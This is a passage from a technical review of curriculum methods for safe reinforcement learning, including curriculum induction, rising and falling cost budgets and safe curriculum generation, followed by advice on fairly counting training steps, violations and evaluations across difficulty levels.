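The bound holds because a student without the teacher can fail either after entering a trigger state or in an episode that never reaches one. Rescues make no difference until the student first enters a trigger state, so the share of episodes that reach one is the same with and without the teacher, and it is at most τᵢ. Episodes that never reach a trigger state are identical in both versions of the task, so at most a share dᵢ of all episodes fail without reaching one. With d = 0.05 and dᵢ = 0, for example, a student that needs rescuing at most 0.05 times per episode will fail in at most 5 per cent of episodes on its own. The bound is cautious because it counts every episode that would have needed a rescue as a failure.

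This condition concerns the finished policy. Safety during training also requires the trigger states to include every unsafe state and surround them, so that no single step from outside the trigger states leads to failure. The student then can't fail, however badly it behaves. The guarantee therefore depends on the person who designs the rescues, who needs some local knowledge of how the system moves. Neither the designer nor the teacher has to know how to do the task.

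### How the teacher learns across students

The teacher improves by training one student after another. Its strategy is a short list of interventions, and the student moves to the next one when its average reward is above one threshold and its rate of excess rescues is below another. A strategy with K switches has K + 1 interventions and 2K thresholds, for a total of 3K + 1 parameters.

The teacher searches for good values with GP-UCB, a method for optimising a quantity that takes a lot of time or resources to measure. GP-UCB fits a statistical model that predicts a student's final score from the 3K + 1 numbers, then tries the values with the best combination of high predicted score and high uncertainty. A new student trains with those values, and its final score is used to update the model. The score is measured by running the trained policy in the original environment, without rescues.

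The researchers first tested this on Frozen Lake, a 10-by-10 grid on which the student must reach a goal without falling into the water. Each move has a 20 per cent chance of taking the student sideways. Two of the three interventions are soft resets, which put the student back where it was one step earlier. One acts when the student is next to the water, and the other when it is two tiles away. The third is a hard reset, which sends a student next to the water back to the start. The teacher learned from 30 students, and the researchers then used its best curriculum to train ten new students for 110,000 steps each. They repeated the whole procedure with three seeds.

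| Frozen Lake | Success after training | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset next to the water | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset two tiles away | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0.0% | 0 |
| Teacher that starts afresh with each student | 57.4% | 0 |
| No rescues | 76.8% | 3,076 |

The learned curriculum starts with soft resets and later switches to hard ones. Soft resets let the student explore near the water and find the goal, but the student also gets used to recovering from mistakes that would end a real episode. Hard resets correct this habit, but a new student trained only with them never finds the goal.

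The teacher in the fifth row of the table uses an earlier method and has to try out the interventions on every new student. Its students did worse than those that had the same soft reset throughout, so adapting to the student isn't enough by itself. The advantage of curriculum induction came from what its teacher had learned from earlier students, so a fair comparison has to count the training those students needed.

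The second test was Lunar Lander, in which the student lands a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground it can't sense. The two interventions use a narrow and a wide funnel above the pad, and each puts a student that leaves its funnel back inside at zero speed. The narrow funnel keeps the student close to the pad, while the wide one lets it experience more of the real problem. The teacher tried 14 curricula on classes of ten students and settled on the narrow funnel followed by the wide one. The table gives the success rate after training, with the average number of failures during training in brackets.

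| Lunar Lander | Standard student | Noisy sensors | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned curriculum | 89.2% (1.7) | 83.4% (2.6) | 92.1% (1.9) |
| Narrow funnel only | 72.7% (0.9) | 63.2% (1.8) | 81.7% (1.3) |
| Wide funnel only | 79.2% (3.5) | 78.8% (4.2) | 72.2% (3.5) |
| No rescues | 88.5% (1,251) | 86.0% (1,696) | 94.5% (1,175) |

The teacher learned only from standard students, so the last two columns show that its curriculum also works for somewhat different students. This matters for robotics, where a team could train the teacher in simulation or on one machine and use its curriculum on another. A few failures remained because the funnels don't block every route to a crash.

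The finished policies were no safer than those trained without rescues. With noisy sensors, students crashed in 13.2 per cent of landings after the learned curriculum and in 10.8 per cent after training without rescues. The guarantee covers only finished policies that meet the student's limits, and a trained network may not meet them. The clear benefit was during training, when failures fell from more than a thousand to about two.

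Curriculum induction also defines safety more narrowly than HASARD and CRAX do. It deals with states that must never occur, whereas a cost budget of 25 lets an agent enter some hazards.

### Raising the budget during training

A teacher can also keep the task fixed and change how much cost the agent is allowed. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) starts with a strict budget and raises it to the target, after observing that agents with lower budgets produced smaller bursts of cost early in training. The method, Simmer, builds on Sauté RL and likewise includes the remaining budget in the agent's observations.

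The remaining budget can matter even when the constraint applies only to average cost. Suppose two routes to a goal cross inside a hazard, and each is short enough to be safe. A robot that switches routes at the crossing could spend too long in the hazard. To choose correctly there, it has to know how much of the budget it has used.

Simmer has two ways of adapting the budget. PI Simmer follows a planned schedule but corrects it when the agent incurs more or less cost than planned. If rₖ is the planned budget for epoch k and cₖ is the cost the agent incurred, the basic update is

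eₖ = rₖ − cₖ

uₖ = K_p eₖ + K_i Σ eⱼ

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ + clip(uₖ, −δ, δ)

The sum adds up recent errors, and the clip function limits the change in one epoch to δ. PPOPID applies the same kind of control to its penalty, but here it adjusts the budget. For example, if the planned budget is 20 and the costs in three successive epochs are 30, 24 and 12, the errors are −10, −4 and 8. With K_p = 0.01 and K_i = 0.005, the values used in the main test, the budget goes from 20 to 19.85, then 19.74, then 19.79. It rises only slightly after the third epoch because the sum still includes the earlier violations.

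Q Simmer has no timetable. It learns by trial and error whether to lower, keep or raise the budget, using these rewards:

| Cost in the last epoch | Lower the budget | Keep it | Raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Close to the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Well below the budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Sootla and colleagues tested PI Simmer and Q Simmer on a pendulum that has to swing upright while avoiding a range of angles on one side. The constraint applied to every episode, so cₖ was the highest episode cost in the epoch. Both versions exceeded the limit in far fewer episodes than the same algorithm with a fixed budget, although an initial burst of violations remained. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer, but it started with more information because someone had to write its schedule. When the constraint applied to average cost instead, including the remaining budget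 in the observations almost eliminated violations on the pendulum, so an adaptive schedule had little left to improve.

On Safety Gym, the team used a fixed schedule that raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. They compared a PID Lagrangian method using this schedule to the same method with a constant budget of 25.

| Task | Final reward, rising / fixed budget | Final cost, rising / fixed | Cost per 100 training steps, rising / fixed |
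|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.2 / 26.2 | 24.6 / 25.6 | 1.77 / 2.51 |
| PointButton1 | 10.4 / 10.5 | 24.4 / 24.0 | 1.83 / 2.56 |
| PointPush1 | 10.3 / 10.5 | 25.9 / 23.6 | 1.77 / 2.28 |
| CarGoal1 | 24.0 / 27.5 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.78 / 2.55 |
| CarButton1 | 1.9 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 1.81 / 2.55 |
| CarPush1 | 8.0 / 6.7 | 17.6 / 19.4 | 1.44 / 2.01 |

The rising budget reduced cost over the whole of training by 22 to 30 per cent, and nearly all of this reduction came from the lower average budget. A Safety Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that always uses a budget of 25 incurs a cost of 2.5 per 100 steps. If the four budgets in the schedule get equal time, they average 17.5, which gives 1.75 per 100 steps. The measured rates are close to these two values on most tasks, so both sets of agents used about as much as they were allowed.

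This is a real reduction in unsafe behaviour, but it doesn't show that the schedule helps agents stay within their budget. An agent that stays at 25 throughout has no violation regret either. To test for smaller bursts, the team would need to report the cost above 25. The agents being compared also differed in more than the schedule. Only those with a rising budget could observe how much of it remained, and their controller had a different setting on three of the six tasks.

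### Lowering the budget instead

The HASARD paper suggests, but does not test, a curriculum that starts with a loose budget and shrinks it to zero, the opposite of a Simmer schedule. It suggests this because agents earned little reward under hard constraints. In Remedy Rush, a loose early budget would let an agent learn which items are harmful, while a Simmer schedule would restrict this learning most at the start, when the agent needs it.

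Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that face strict limits only after training. Their curriculum starts with looser limits and tightens them, either on a timetable or in response to the agent's behaviour. Agents trained this way earned higher reward in deployment than agents trained under the strict limits alone. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, also tighten constraints gradually, at a pace that depends on the agent's progress. Their method covers resource limits as well as safety requirements, and one application is shortening the reasoning text that language models produce.

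A rising budget reduces cost early in training, when the agent is least skilled, but the agent may learn to do nothing. A falling budget makes reward easier to find but allows more unsafe behaviour while the agent learns, so it suits a simulator, where collisions do no damage. On a physical robot, a rising budget seems better if the first useful actions are also safe, as they are on the staircase in Precipice Plunge.

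Shrinking the budget to zero creates a further problem for Lagrangian methods. PPOLag lowers its penalty weight λ only when cost is below the budget, which can't happen when the budget is zero. One period of unsafe behavior would permanently raise the penalty, even if the agent later learned to behave safely. A curriculum could avoid this by stopping at a small positive budget or by fixing λ for the last stage.

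### Choosing tasks by reward and cost

Most automatic curricula choose tasks based on the agent's performance or rate of improvement, not on cost. In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) studied the use of such curricula to train safe learning algorithms. A few numbers set each task's goal position and tolerance, which is how close the agent must get to succeed. The curriculum can make a task easier by moving the goal nearer or increasing the tolerance.

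The CURROT method gradually moves goals from easy positions to the target positions, keeping only goals at which the agent already earns enough reward. In a maze with a hazardous area between the start and the target, it moves the goals straight across the hazard, so the agent must either enter the hazard or fail the task.

In an invented example of the trade-off, a teacher can place the next goal inside a hazard or on a clear path around it. The budget is 5, and each training stage lasts 100 episodes.

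| | Goal in the hazard | Goal on the clear path |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in success on the target task, per stage | 6 points | 4 points |
| Expected cost per episode | 12 | 3 |
| Excess cost per stage | 700 | 0 |

A teacher that considers only progress chooses the hazard. If the gains stay constant, the agent improves by 24 points in four stages and accumulates 2,800 units of excess cost. On the clear path, the same improvement takes six stages and adds no excess cost. A teacher could instead subtract w points for every unit by which a task's expected cost exceeds the budget. The hazard would then score 6 − 7w, and the teacher would choose the clear path whenever w is greater than 2/7, or about 0.29. However, the weight would again have to be chosen in advance, which is difficult. A fixed cost limit for tasks needs no weight, but it could rule out both tasks early in training, when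 their expected costs might be 12 and 8.

Koprulu and colleagues deal with this by changing the teacher's priorities as the agent improves. Their method, safe curriculum generation (SCG), has three phases:

1. SCG looks for tasks with low cost. It keeps a collection of tasks whose cost is no higher than the collection's median, so it can make progress even if no task is safe yet. This phase ends when the median falls below a cost threshold.
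2. It looks for tasks with high reward in the same way, until the median reward passes a reward threshold.
3. It moves the tasks towards the target, keeping only those that meet both thresholds.

In the first two phases, SCG creates new tasks near the ones with the highest weights. The weight of task i is

wᵢ = α wᵢᶜ + (1 − α) wᵢʳ

where wᵢᶜ is larger the further the task's cost is below the median, and wᵢʳ is larger the further its reward is above the median. SCG starts with α = 1, so that only cost counts, and can lower it gradually to let reward influence the choice. SCG measures the reward an agent earns on a task instead of predicting how much it will learn there, so the invented teacher above is only a rough model of it.

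### Whether ordinary curricula raise violations

Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with five ordinary automatic curricula, direct training on the target tasks, and two simple modifications of CURROT. One modification subtracts cost from reward when choosing tasks, and the other considers only cost. Every agent learned with PPOLag and a budget of zero. The main tests were a maze with ten seeds and two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, driving a car to a goal and pushing a box, with five seeds each. The paper reports the results in charts without exact values.

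Ordinary curricula increased violations in the maze, where direct training had the lowest regret of any method. On the two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, however, direct training was among the worst. A curriculum that ignores cost can therefore make training less safe than no curriculum, but it doesn't always. Direct training also failed to learn the tasks reliably, so its good safety record in the maze may be another case of an agent staying safe by doing little.

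In all three environments, SCG's median agent finished with no cost and the highest success rate. CURROT matched these results only in the maze, and with more regret during training. Koprulu and colleagues describe SCG as having the lowest regret, but this is true only among methods that also learned the task well. In the maze, the two modified versions of CURROT had regret similar to or lower than SCG's, although their success varied a lot between runs.

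The zero budget in these experiments probably makes early violations especially harmful. It prevents PPOLag's penalty weight from falling, so an agent that CURROT sends through the hazard has a higher penalty weight for the rest of training. This could make the agent too cautious to finish the task later. Repeating the experiments with a positive budget would show how much of SCG's advantage depends on this setting.

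Regret also depends on which tasks the agent trains on. SCG reduces it partly by keeping the agent away from the target tasks until it is ready. Koprulu and colleagues also tested the agents on the target tasks throughout training and calculated regret from those tests instead. By this measure, SCG's regret took the longest to level off in the maze. Its agents were safe on the tasks they practised but would have been unsafe on the target tasks for longer than CURROT's.

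The team also tested SCG on the box-pushing task with parts removed. Skipping the separate searches for safe and rewarding tasks and starting in the third phase gave the most regret and a lower success rate. Skipping only the search for safe tasks increased regret slightly, but several runs ended with unsafe policies. Skipping only the search for rewarding tasks kept regret about as low as in the full method but slowed learning a little. The search for safe tasks seems to matter more for safety, as intended, though five seeds are few for comparing such similar versions.

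SCG is also sensitive to its settings. The main experiments used a final α of 0.75 on this task. A value of 0.5, which weights cost and reward equally, produced the most regret. Halving the cost threshold reduced regret in some runs but made the results less consistent, and several agents ended with some cost on the target tasks.

### What each method needs and promises

| Method | What it needs | Safety during training | Safety at the end |
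|---|---|---|---|
| Switching when ready | an ordered list of tasks | less regret in tests, no guarantee | no guarantee, and the agent may not reach the target |
| Curriculum induction | resets that work, and a teacher trained on earlier students | guaranteed if the trigger states surround all unsafe states | guaranteed if the policy meets the student's limits |
| Rising budget | budgets at which the agent can do the task, and the remaining budget as an input | less cost in tests, no guarantee | no guarantee |
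| Falling budget | a setting where early violations are acceptable | none, and early violations are likely | no guarantee |
| Safe curriculum generation | numbers that set the task, and safe tasks to start from | less regret than other successful curricula in tests, no guarantee | no cost for the median agent in tests, no guarantee |

Only curriculum induction offers a safety guarantee during training. The other methods make violations less likely or less severe. Curriculum induction also has the most demanding requirements. Some machines already have suitable resets, such as a system that prevents a drone from stalling, but for many others, building a reset that always works could be as hard as the original task. Koprulu and colleagues suggest combining SCG with a learning algorithm that has its own safety guarantee, and Sootla and colleagues suggest adding resets to Simmer.

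None of the methods strictly requires a simulator, but changing the task is much easier in one. SCG rearranges the goals many times during training, which is simple in software but laborious in a real room. Changing the budget does not alter the surroundings, so it is the easiest method to use on a physical robot. Sootla and colleagues recommend changing the budget for new, poorly understood tasks, and curriculum induction when a teacher trained on one task can be used for another.

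Switching levels when the agent is ready is the easiest method to adopt for HASARD and CRAX, because their built-in levels are already in order. The test for moving on would need a minimum reward as well as a cost limit, because otherwise a Spider Lift robot that falls over immediately would pass.

SCG could use CRAX's numerical settings to create tasks between the levels, for example with speed limits between those of Levels 1 and 3. But SCG favours low-cost tasks, and its teacher would classify Level 1 as safe even while the robot practised running at speeds that Level 3 forbids. The teacher could solve this by measuring every task's cost against the Level 3 limit, which would need no extra training because the simulator already records the robot's speed.

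## Counting the training done on easier levels

A curriculum agent has already practiced on easier levels when it starts Level 3. That practice used simulator time and may have involved collisions, falls or speeding. To compare the agent fairly with one trained directly on Level 3, researchers have to count the simulator time and incidents from all of each agent's training.

### Steps, tuning runs and teachers

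Environment steps are the easiest to count. In CRAX's curriculum test, Tomilin and colleagues divided the agent's training steps equally among the three levels, so the total matched direct training. HASARD's comparison at 300 million steps used the same approach. If both agents reached the same reward, counting only the steps on Level 3 would make the curriculum look three times as fast as direct training.

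Steps are an imperfect measure of computing time. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once. Simulation took about twice as long per step in the first minutes as at the end, because the robots started close together and often crashed, which gave the simulator more contacts to compute. Training hours and the hardware used are therefore worth reporting alongside steps.

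Tuning can use more steps than the experiment itself. CRAX's published tests of PPOLag's general settings cover 11 combinations per task, each run with three seeds of 300 million steps. That is 9.9 billion steps per task, almost twice the 5 billion in the ten main runs. The main results use the default settings, so these tests gave PPOLag no advantage there. A curriculum adds settings to tune, such as the length of each stage. A researcher who tries five schedules and reports the best one should spend the same number of steps tuning direct training.

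An adaptive teacher may need far more training than the student it finally teaches. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, the teacher trained 140 students on Lunar Lander before it settled on a curriculum, and each of them started from scratch. If n later students use the finished curriculum, each one's share of the training is

1 + 140/n

student runs. This is 141 for a single student and 2 for 140 students. Direct training needs one run and ended with almost the same success rate, so the curriculum saves no steps however many students use it.

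The result is different for failures. Students under the worse of the two single rescues failed 3.5 times on average. If the teacher's 140 trial students averaged no more than that, they had at most 490 failures in total, while a single student without rescues had 1,251. The curriculum would therefore prevent failures overall even if only one student used it. Adding steps and failures into one score would hide this trade-off.

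### Two measures of a whole training run

Two agents can finish with the same reward and cost after very different training. Tomilin and colleagues use two measures to capture the difference. The first is reward efficiency, the area under the reward curve on a standard scale:

RewEff = [1 / (R* (T₁ − T₀))] ∫ R(t) dt

Here R(t) is the average reward per episode after t environment steps, and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to the end, T₁. R* is the highest final reward among the compared algorithms on that task, with final reward averaged over the last tenth of training. The CRAX team leaves unconstrained PPO out of R*. Otherwise, every safe algorithm would score close to zero on tasks where acting safely greatly reduces reward.

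Suppose two agents both end at a reward of 100 after 500 million steps. One improves steadily for the first 100 million steps and then stays at 100, which gives it an efficiency of 0.9. The other improves steadily throughout and has an efficiency of 0.5.

The second agent would score 0.5 even if it were the only one in the comparison, although the CRAX paper states that the best method on each task scores near 1 by construction. Only the best method's final reward divided by R* has to be near 1. The scores also depend on which algorithms are compared, since a new one with a higher final reward would raise R* and lower the others' efficiency.

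The second measure is cumulative violation, the average excess over the cost budget d as a fraction of that budget:

CumViol = [1 / (d (T₁ − T₀))] ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

C(t) is the average cost per episode after t steps. A value of 0.5 means that cost exceeded the budget by an average of half the budget over training. As with Toonen and Simão's constraint violation regret, cost below the budget does not offset cost above it.

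Dividing by the length of training makes it easy to compare tasks but can mislead when runs differ in length. If two runs have the same cumulative violation and equally long episodes, but one run is twice as long, the longer run contains twice as much excess cost. Early falls cause a similar problem because they shorten episodes. A robot that incurs a cost of 50 in every 200-step episode accumulates ten times as much cost per million steps as one that incurs 50 in every 2,000-step episode, yet both get the same score. Reporting total excess cost as well deals with both problems.

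Averaging the runs before calculating the measure can also hide violations. Suppose d is 25 and two runs have costs of 0 and 50 throughout. Their average cost is 25, so the averaged curve has no excess. Calculating the measure for each run and then averaging gives 0.5.

The formula divides by zero when the budget is zero. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a racing task with a zero budget, in which an agent that explores is bound to break the limit at first. The paper plots the running total of violations and compares slopes, since a flatter curve means fewer new violations. On a task with a speed limit, it counts the episodes that break the limit. Its method broke the limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes, and the methods it was compared with did so far more often, whether or not their final policies were safe.

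### How CRAX's algorithms got to their final scores

The CRAX paper reports reward efficiency and cumulative violation for four algorithms at Level 1. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency (0.59), followed by PPOLag (0.51) and PPOPID (0.48). P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any of the four algorithms exceeded the budget, except Point Circle.

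P3O's slow-growing penalty may explain both its fast learning and its violations. The penalty coefficient starts at 0.01 and grows by 10 per cent at a time, so it needs 49 increases to reach 1, whereas PPOLag's λ can pass 1 in a single update if cost is very high. The two coefficients work slightly differently, but P3O's agents probably have longer than PPOLag's to look for reward before the penalty matters.

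On Humanoid Velocity, P3O, PPOLag and PPOPID all exceeded the budget during training but ended within it. P3O's cumulative violation was above 1, which means its average excess over the whole of training was more than the full budget. A short period of very high cost could produce that figure. Unconstrained PPO's final cost of 1,153 exceeds the budget by 45 times the budget, so 11 million of the 500 million steps at that cost would be enough. Despite the violation, P3O's final reward was a third lower than PPOLag's.

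Reward efficiency doesn't measure safety, so an agent can score well by exceeding the limit early. FOCOPS had the highest efficiency on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach. On Point Push, all four algorithms noticeably exceeded the limit during training, so FOCOPS's lead there doesn't mean it learned safely.

The paper doesn't report cumulative violation for the curriculum runs or for the agents that started from unconstrained PPO. The agents that started from PPO trained on Level 3 without regard to cost for the first half of their steps. In Point Goal, PPO's final cost at that level is 192.7. If cost averaged that much over the first half, those steps alone would add about 3.4 to the whole run's cumulative violation.

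### How much a violation on an easy level should count

The treatment of early violations can decide whether a curriculum looks safer than direct training. In this invented example, the budget is 25. A curriculum agent trains on three levels for equal numbers of steps, with average costs of 40, 30 and 24. Its excess costs are 15, 5 and 0, so its cumulative violation is

(15 + 5 + 0) / (3 × 25) ≈ 0.27

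An agent trained directly on Level 3 has a constant cost of 35, which gives 10/25 = 0.40. The curriculum looks safer, but other ways of counting give other answers:

| What the researcher counts | Curriculum | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| All violations equally | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Violations on Level 3 only | 0 | 0.40 |
| Violations on Levels 1 and 2 at half weight | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Violations on Levels 1 and 2 at double weight | 0.53 | 0.40 |

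Leaving the easy levels out of the count makes the curriculum look perfectly safe. Giving them a weight above 1.5 reverses the original conclusion.

Violations on an easier level can reasonably be given less or more weight than those on a harder one. If a physical robot trains among foam blocks on Level 1 and glass cabinets on Level 3, a collision on Level 1 matters less. In Humanoid Velocity, there is a case for giving Level 1 violations more weight, because a robot that breaks the Level 1 speed limit is moving at least twice as fast as Level 3 allows. By default, each step above the limit counts the same at both levels.

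When the levels differ in their rules, a researcher can avoid choosing weights by applying the Level 3 rule to every stage. Suppose the hypothetical agent's costs would then be 70, 45 and 24, because much of what it did on the easier levels was allowed there but not on Level 3. Its cumulative violation would be 0.87, more than twice that of direct training. This doesn't work when the levels differ in their hazards, because training in a room with four hazards doesn't show what the agent would have hit in a room with ten. In that case the best option is to publish the excess cost of each stage so that readers can apply their own weights.

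Total excess cost also depends on the length of training. If the direct agent learned the task in half as many steps, its cumulative violation would still be 0.40, but its total excess cost would be a quarter lower than the curriculum agent's.

### When success makes the task harder

Training curves are hard to compare when a curriculum gives better agents harder tasks. For example, Rudin and his team trained robots on 8-metre squares of simulated ground, which could be flat, sloped, rough, covered with obstacles or built as stairs. Each robot starts in the middle of a square, and if it walks off, it starts its next episode on a harder one. If it covers less than half the distance that its commanded speed requires, it moves to an easier one. From the easiest level to the hardest, the height of the steps and obstacles increases from 5 to 20 centimetres, and the slopes steepen from 0 to 25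 degrees.

Under such a rule, a better robot can have a lower training reward. Here are two invented agents:

| | Reward on Level 1 | Reward on Level 3 | Level it now trains on | Reward on its training curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 60 | 10 | Level 1 | 60 |
| Strong agent | 90 | 45 | Level 3 | 45 |

The strong agent is better on both levels, but its training curve is lower. Cost during training is misleading in the same way, since an agent that stays on an easy level meets few hazards.

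Rudin and colleagues had this problem when they wanted to know how many robots to train at once. To compare results by total reward, they had to switch off the curriculum, lower the highest steps and train on the full range of difficulties from the start. They evaluated the finished policy by its success on terrain of fixed difficulty instead. Nearly all robots managed stairs with steps up to 20 centimetres high, the highest they had trained on. Success on scattered obstacles fell steadily as the obstacles got higher. The robots could not climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees, though some slid down them without crashing.

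The level a robot reaches isn't a good substitute for such tests, because it depends on the rule for moving up and down. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses a ten-level version of the same curriculum, but it starts robots on random levels and moves down every robot that fails to leave its terrain. A robot that covers 70 per cent of the distance would stay on its level under the original rule but move down under this one. The terrain also differs between studies. *SleepWalking* (2026) raises difficulty during training too, with stairs of up to 25 centimetres, so its top level is a harder climb.

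The solution is to pause training at regular intervals and test a frozen copy of every agent on the same levels. In a simulator, this adds little computation. Testing on all three levels of a CRAX task, with 128 episodes of 1,000 steps on each, takes 384,000 steps, so doing this every 10 million steps would add about 4 per cent to a run of 500 million. On a physical robot, collisions during tests are real too, so they belong in the count. Testing an unskilled robot on the hardest level every hour would defeat the purpose of protecting it with a curriculum, so early tests are better done in simulation.

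Costs from training are still a useful record of harm, since those violations happened, and are misleading only if a researcher reads them as a measure of skill.

### Versions the agent never trained on

Even on a fixed set of levels, an agent that trained on all of them can look more capable than it is. *LevDoom* (Tomilin, Dai and colleagues, 2022) tested how well agents cope with harder versions of a known task. Like HASARD, LevDoom uses Doom, and it has four scenarios with five levels each. Level 0 is the original game, and higher levels combine more changes. In Defend the Center, where the agent has to stay alive among enemies, Level 1 makes one change, such as new wall textures or faster enemies. Levels 2 and 3 combine two and three changes, and Level 4 combines them all.

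Popular learning algorithms failed in LevDoom's modified versions and did worse at higher levels. Most of the changes would make no difference to a human player, according to *DoomSuite*, a companion collection of the same environments. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from unfamiliar images rather than a harder game. LevDoom has no cost budget, so its results don't show whether an agent that fails on an unfamiliar version also becomes unsafe.

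The curriculum agent has seen three levels and the directly trained agent only one, so some of the curriculum agent's advantage could come from variety rather than the order of the levels. A third agent, trained for the same number of steps on a random mixture of the levels, would separate the two effects. If this third agent does as well as the curriculum agent, the order doesn't matter.

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games with procedurally generated layouts that vary greatly in difficulty. (Procgen calls each layout a level.) In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that in many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more layouts improved agents' performance on the training layouts themselves. They attribute this to an implicit curriculum, since a large random set includes easy layouts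 where an agent can learn skills for the hard ones. When they trained PPO on a single layout in each of eight games, chosen because it was hard to explore, it earned no reward in any of them after 200 million steps.

Cobbe's team also tested something close to a built-in curriculum with fixed maps. Agents played the same layouts in the same order, moving on whenever they completed one. They became good at the first several and seemed to be making progress, but when the team then chose layouts at random, it found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on new ones. A curriculum with fixed maps could give the same false impression of progress. Random layouts reduce this risk in Safety Gym and CRAX, but an agent can still overfit to the particular settings of the three levels.

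A researcher can test for this with settings between and beyond the levels. For example, after training an agent on 4, 7 and 10 hazards in Reacher Reach, the researcher could test it on 9 and then 12. The results need to include both reward and cost, because the agent may reach its target among 12 hazards only by going through several of them.

An agent can also forget earlier levels. Rudin's robots return to a random level after completing the hardest one partly to prevent this. Another Doom benchmark, COOM, was built to study learning on a sequence of tasks. According to Farama Foundation's *Third-party environments*, it combines eight scenarios, each with at least two difficulty levels, into sequences of 4, 8 or 16 tasks. A simple way to check for forgetting in a built-in curriculum is to run the final policy on Levels 1 and 2 as well as Level 3.

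### Different training budgets for easy and hard tasks

Procgen has an easy and a hard mode, and its designers recommend a different amount of training for each:

| Procgen mode | Training steps | Approximate GPU time per game | Training layouts for tests on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 million | 3 hours | 200 |
| Hard | 200 million | 24 hours | 500 |

Procgen allots 25 million steps to its easy mode, which is for researchers with limited computing power, and 200 million to its hard mode. CRAX uses 500 million steps at every level, so low scores at Level 3 may partly reflect training that stopped too early. A curriculum could also divide its steps in Procgen's proportions, which would devote 11 per cent of training to the easier tasks. The share is two thirds in HASARD and CRAX, and 10 per cent in Toonen and Simão's schedule.

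Scores from the two modes aren't directly comparable. Cobbe and colleagues rescale rewards with

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

and use separate limits for each mode. R_min is the score of an agent that can't see the game, and R_max is roughly the best achievable score. In the shooting game StarPilot, these limits are 2.5 and 64 in easy mode, and 1.5 and 35 in hard mode. A reward of 30 is therefore 45 per cent of the way to the top in easy mode but 85 per cent in hard mode.

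Researchers soon departed from these budgets to save computing time. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) reused settings from easy mode in hard mode. It also ran fewer copies of the game in parallel than Cobbe's team did, and warned that its hard-mode baselines aren't directly comparable with theirs. A competition described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) allowed only 8 million steps and 200 training layouts, to reward methods that learn quickly.

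*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses easy mode, training on 200 layouts and testing on new ones. This is a sound test of generalisation, but 200 layouts is a small training set. In the original experiments, which used hard mode, agents needed as many as 10,000 training layouts before they did about as well on new layouts as on familiar ones. A good score in easy mode is also weak evidence about hard mode, just as safety at Level 1 is weak evidence about Level 3.

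### A reporting protocol

Most of the items below need only better records or extra test episodes. The main exception is the random mixture, which requires another set of training runs.

| Report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Environment steps on every level, with hours and hardware | Mistaking uncounted practice for faster learning |
| Tuning steps for each agent, including rejected schedules | Comparing a tuned curriculum with untuned direct training |
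| The teacher's steps and failures, and how many students share them | Treating the teacher's training as free |
| Excess cost at each stage, as a total and as cumulative violation, calculated for each run | Hiding early violations behind a safe final policy, a longer run or an average over seeds |
| Cost under the Level 3 rule at every stage, where the rules differ | Counting behaviour as safe that the target level forbids |
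| Regular tests of all agents on the same levels | Mistaking a harder task for a worse agent |
| The final policy's reward and cost on all levels | Overlooking skills the agent has forgotten |
| A comparison agent trained on a random mixture of the levels | Crediting the order for gains that came from variety |
| Reward and cost on at least one setting outside the training levels | Mistaking adaptation to three settings for a general skill |
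| The level or mode, training steps and number of layouts beside every score | Comparing results from easy and hard tasks as if they were the same |
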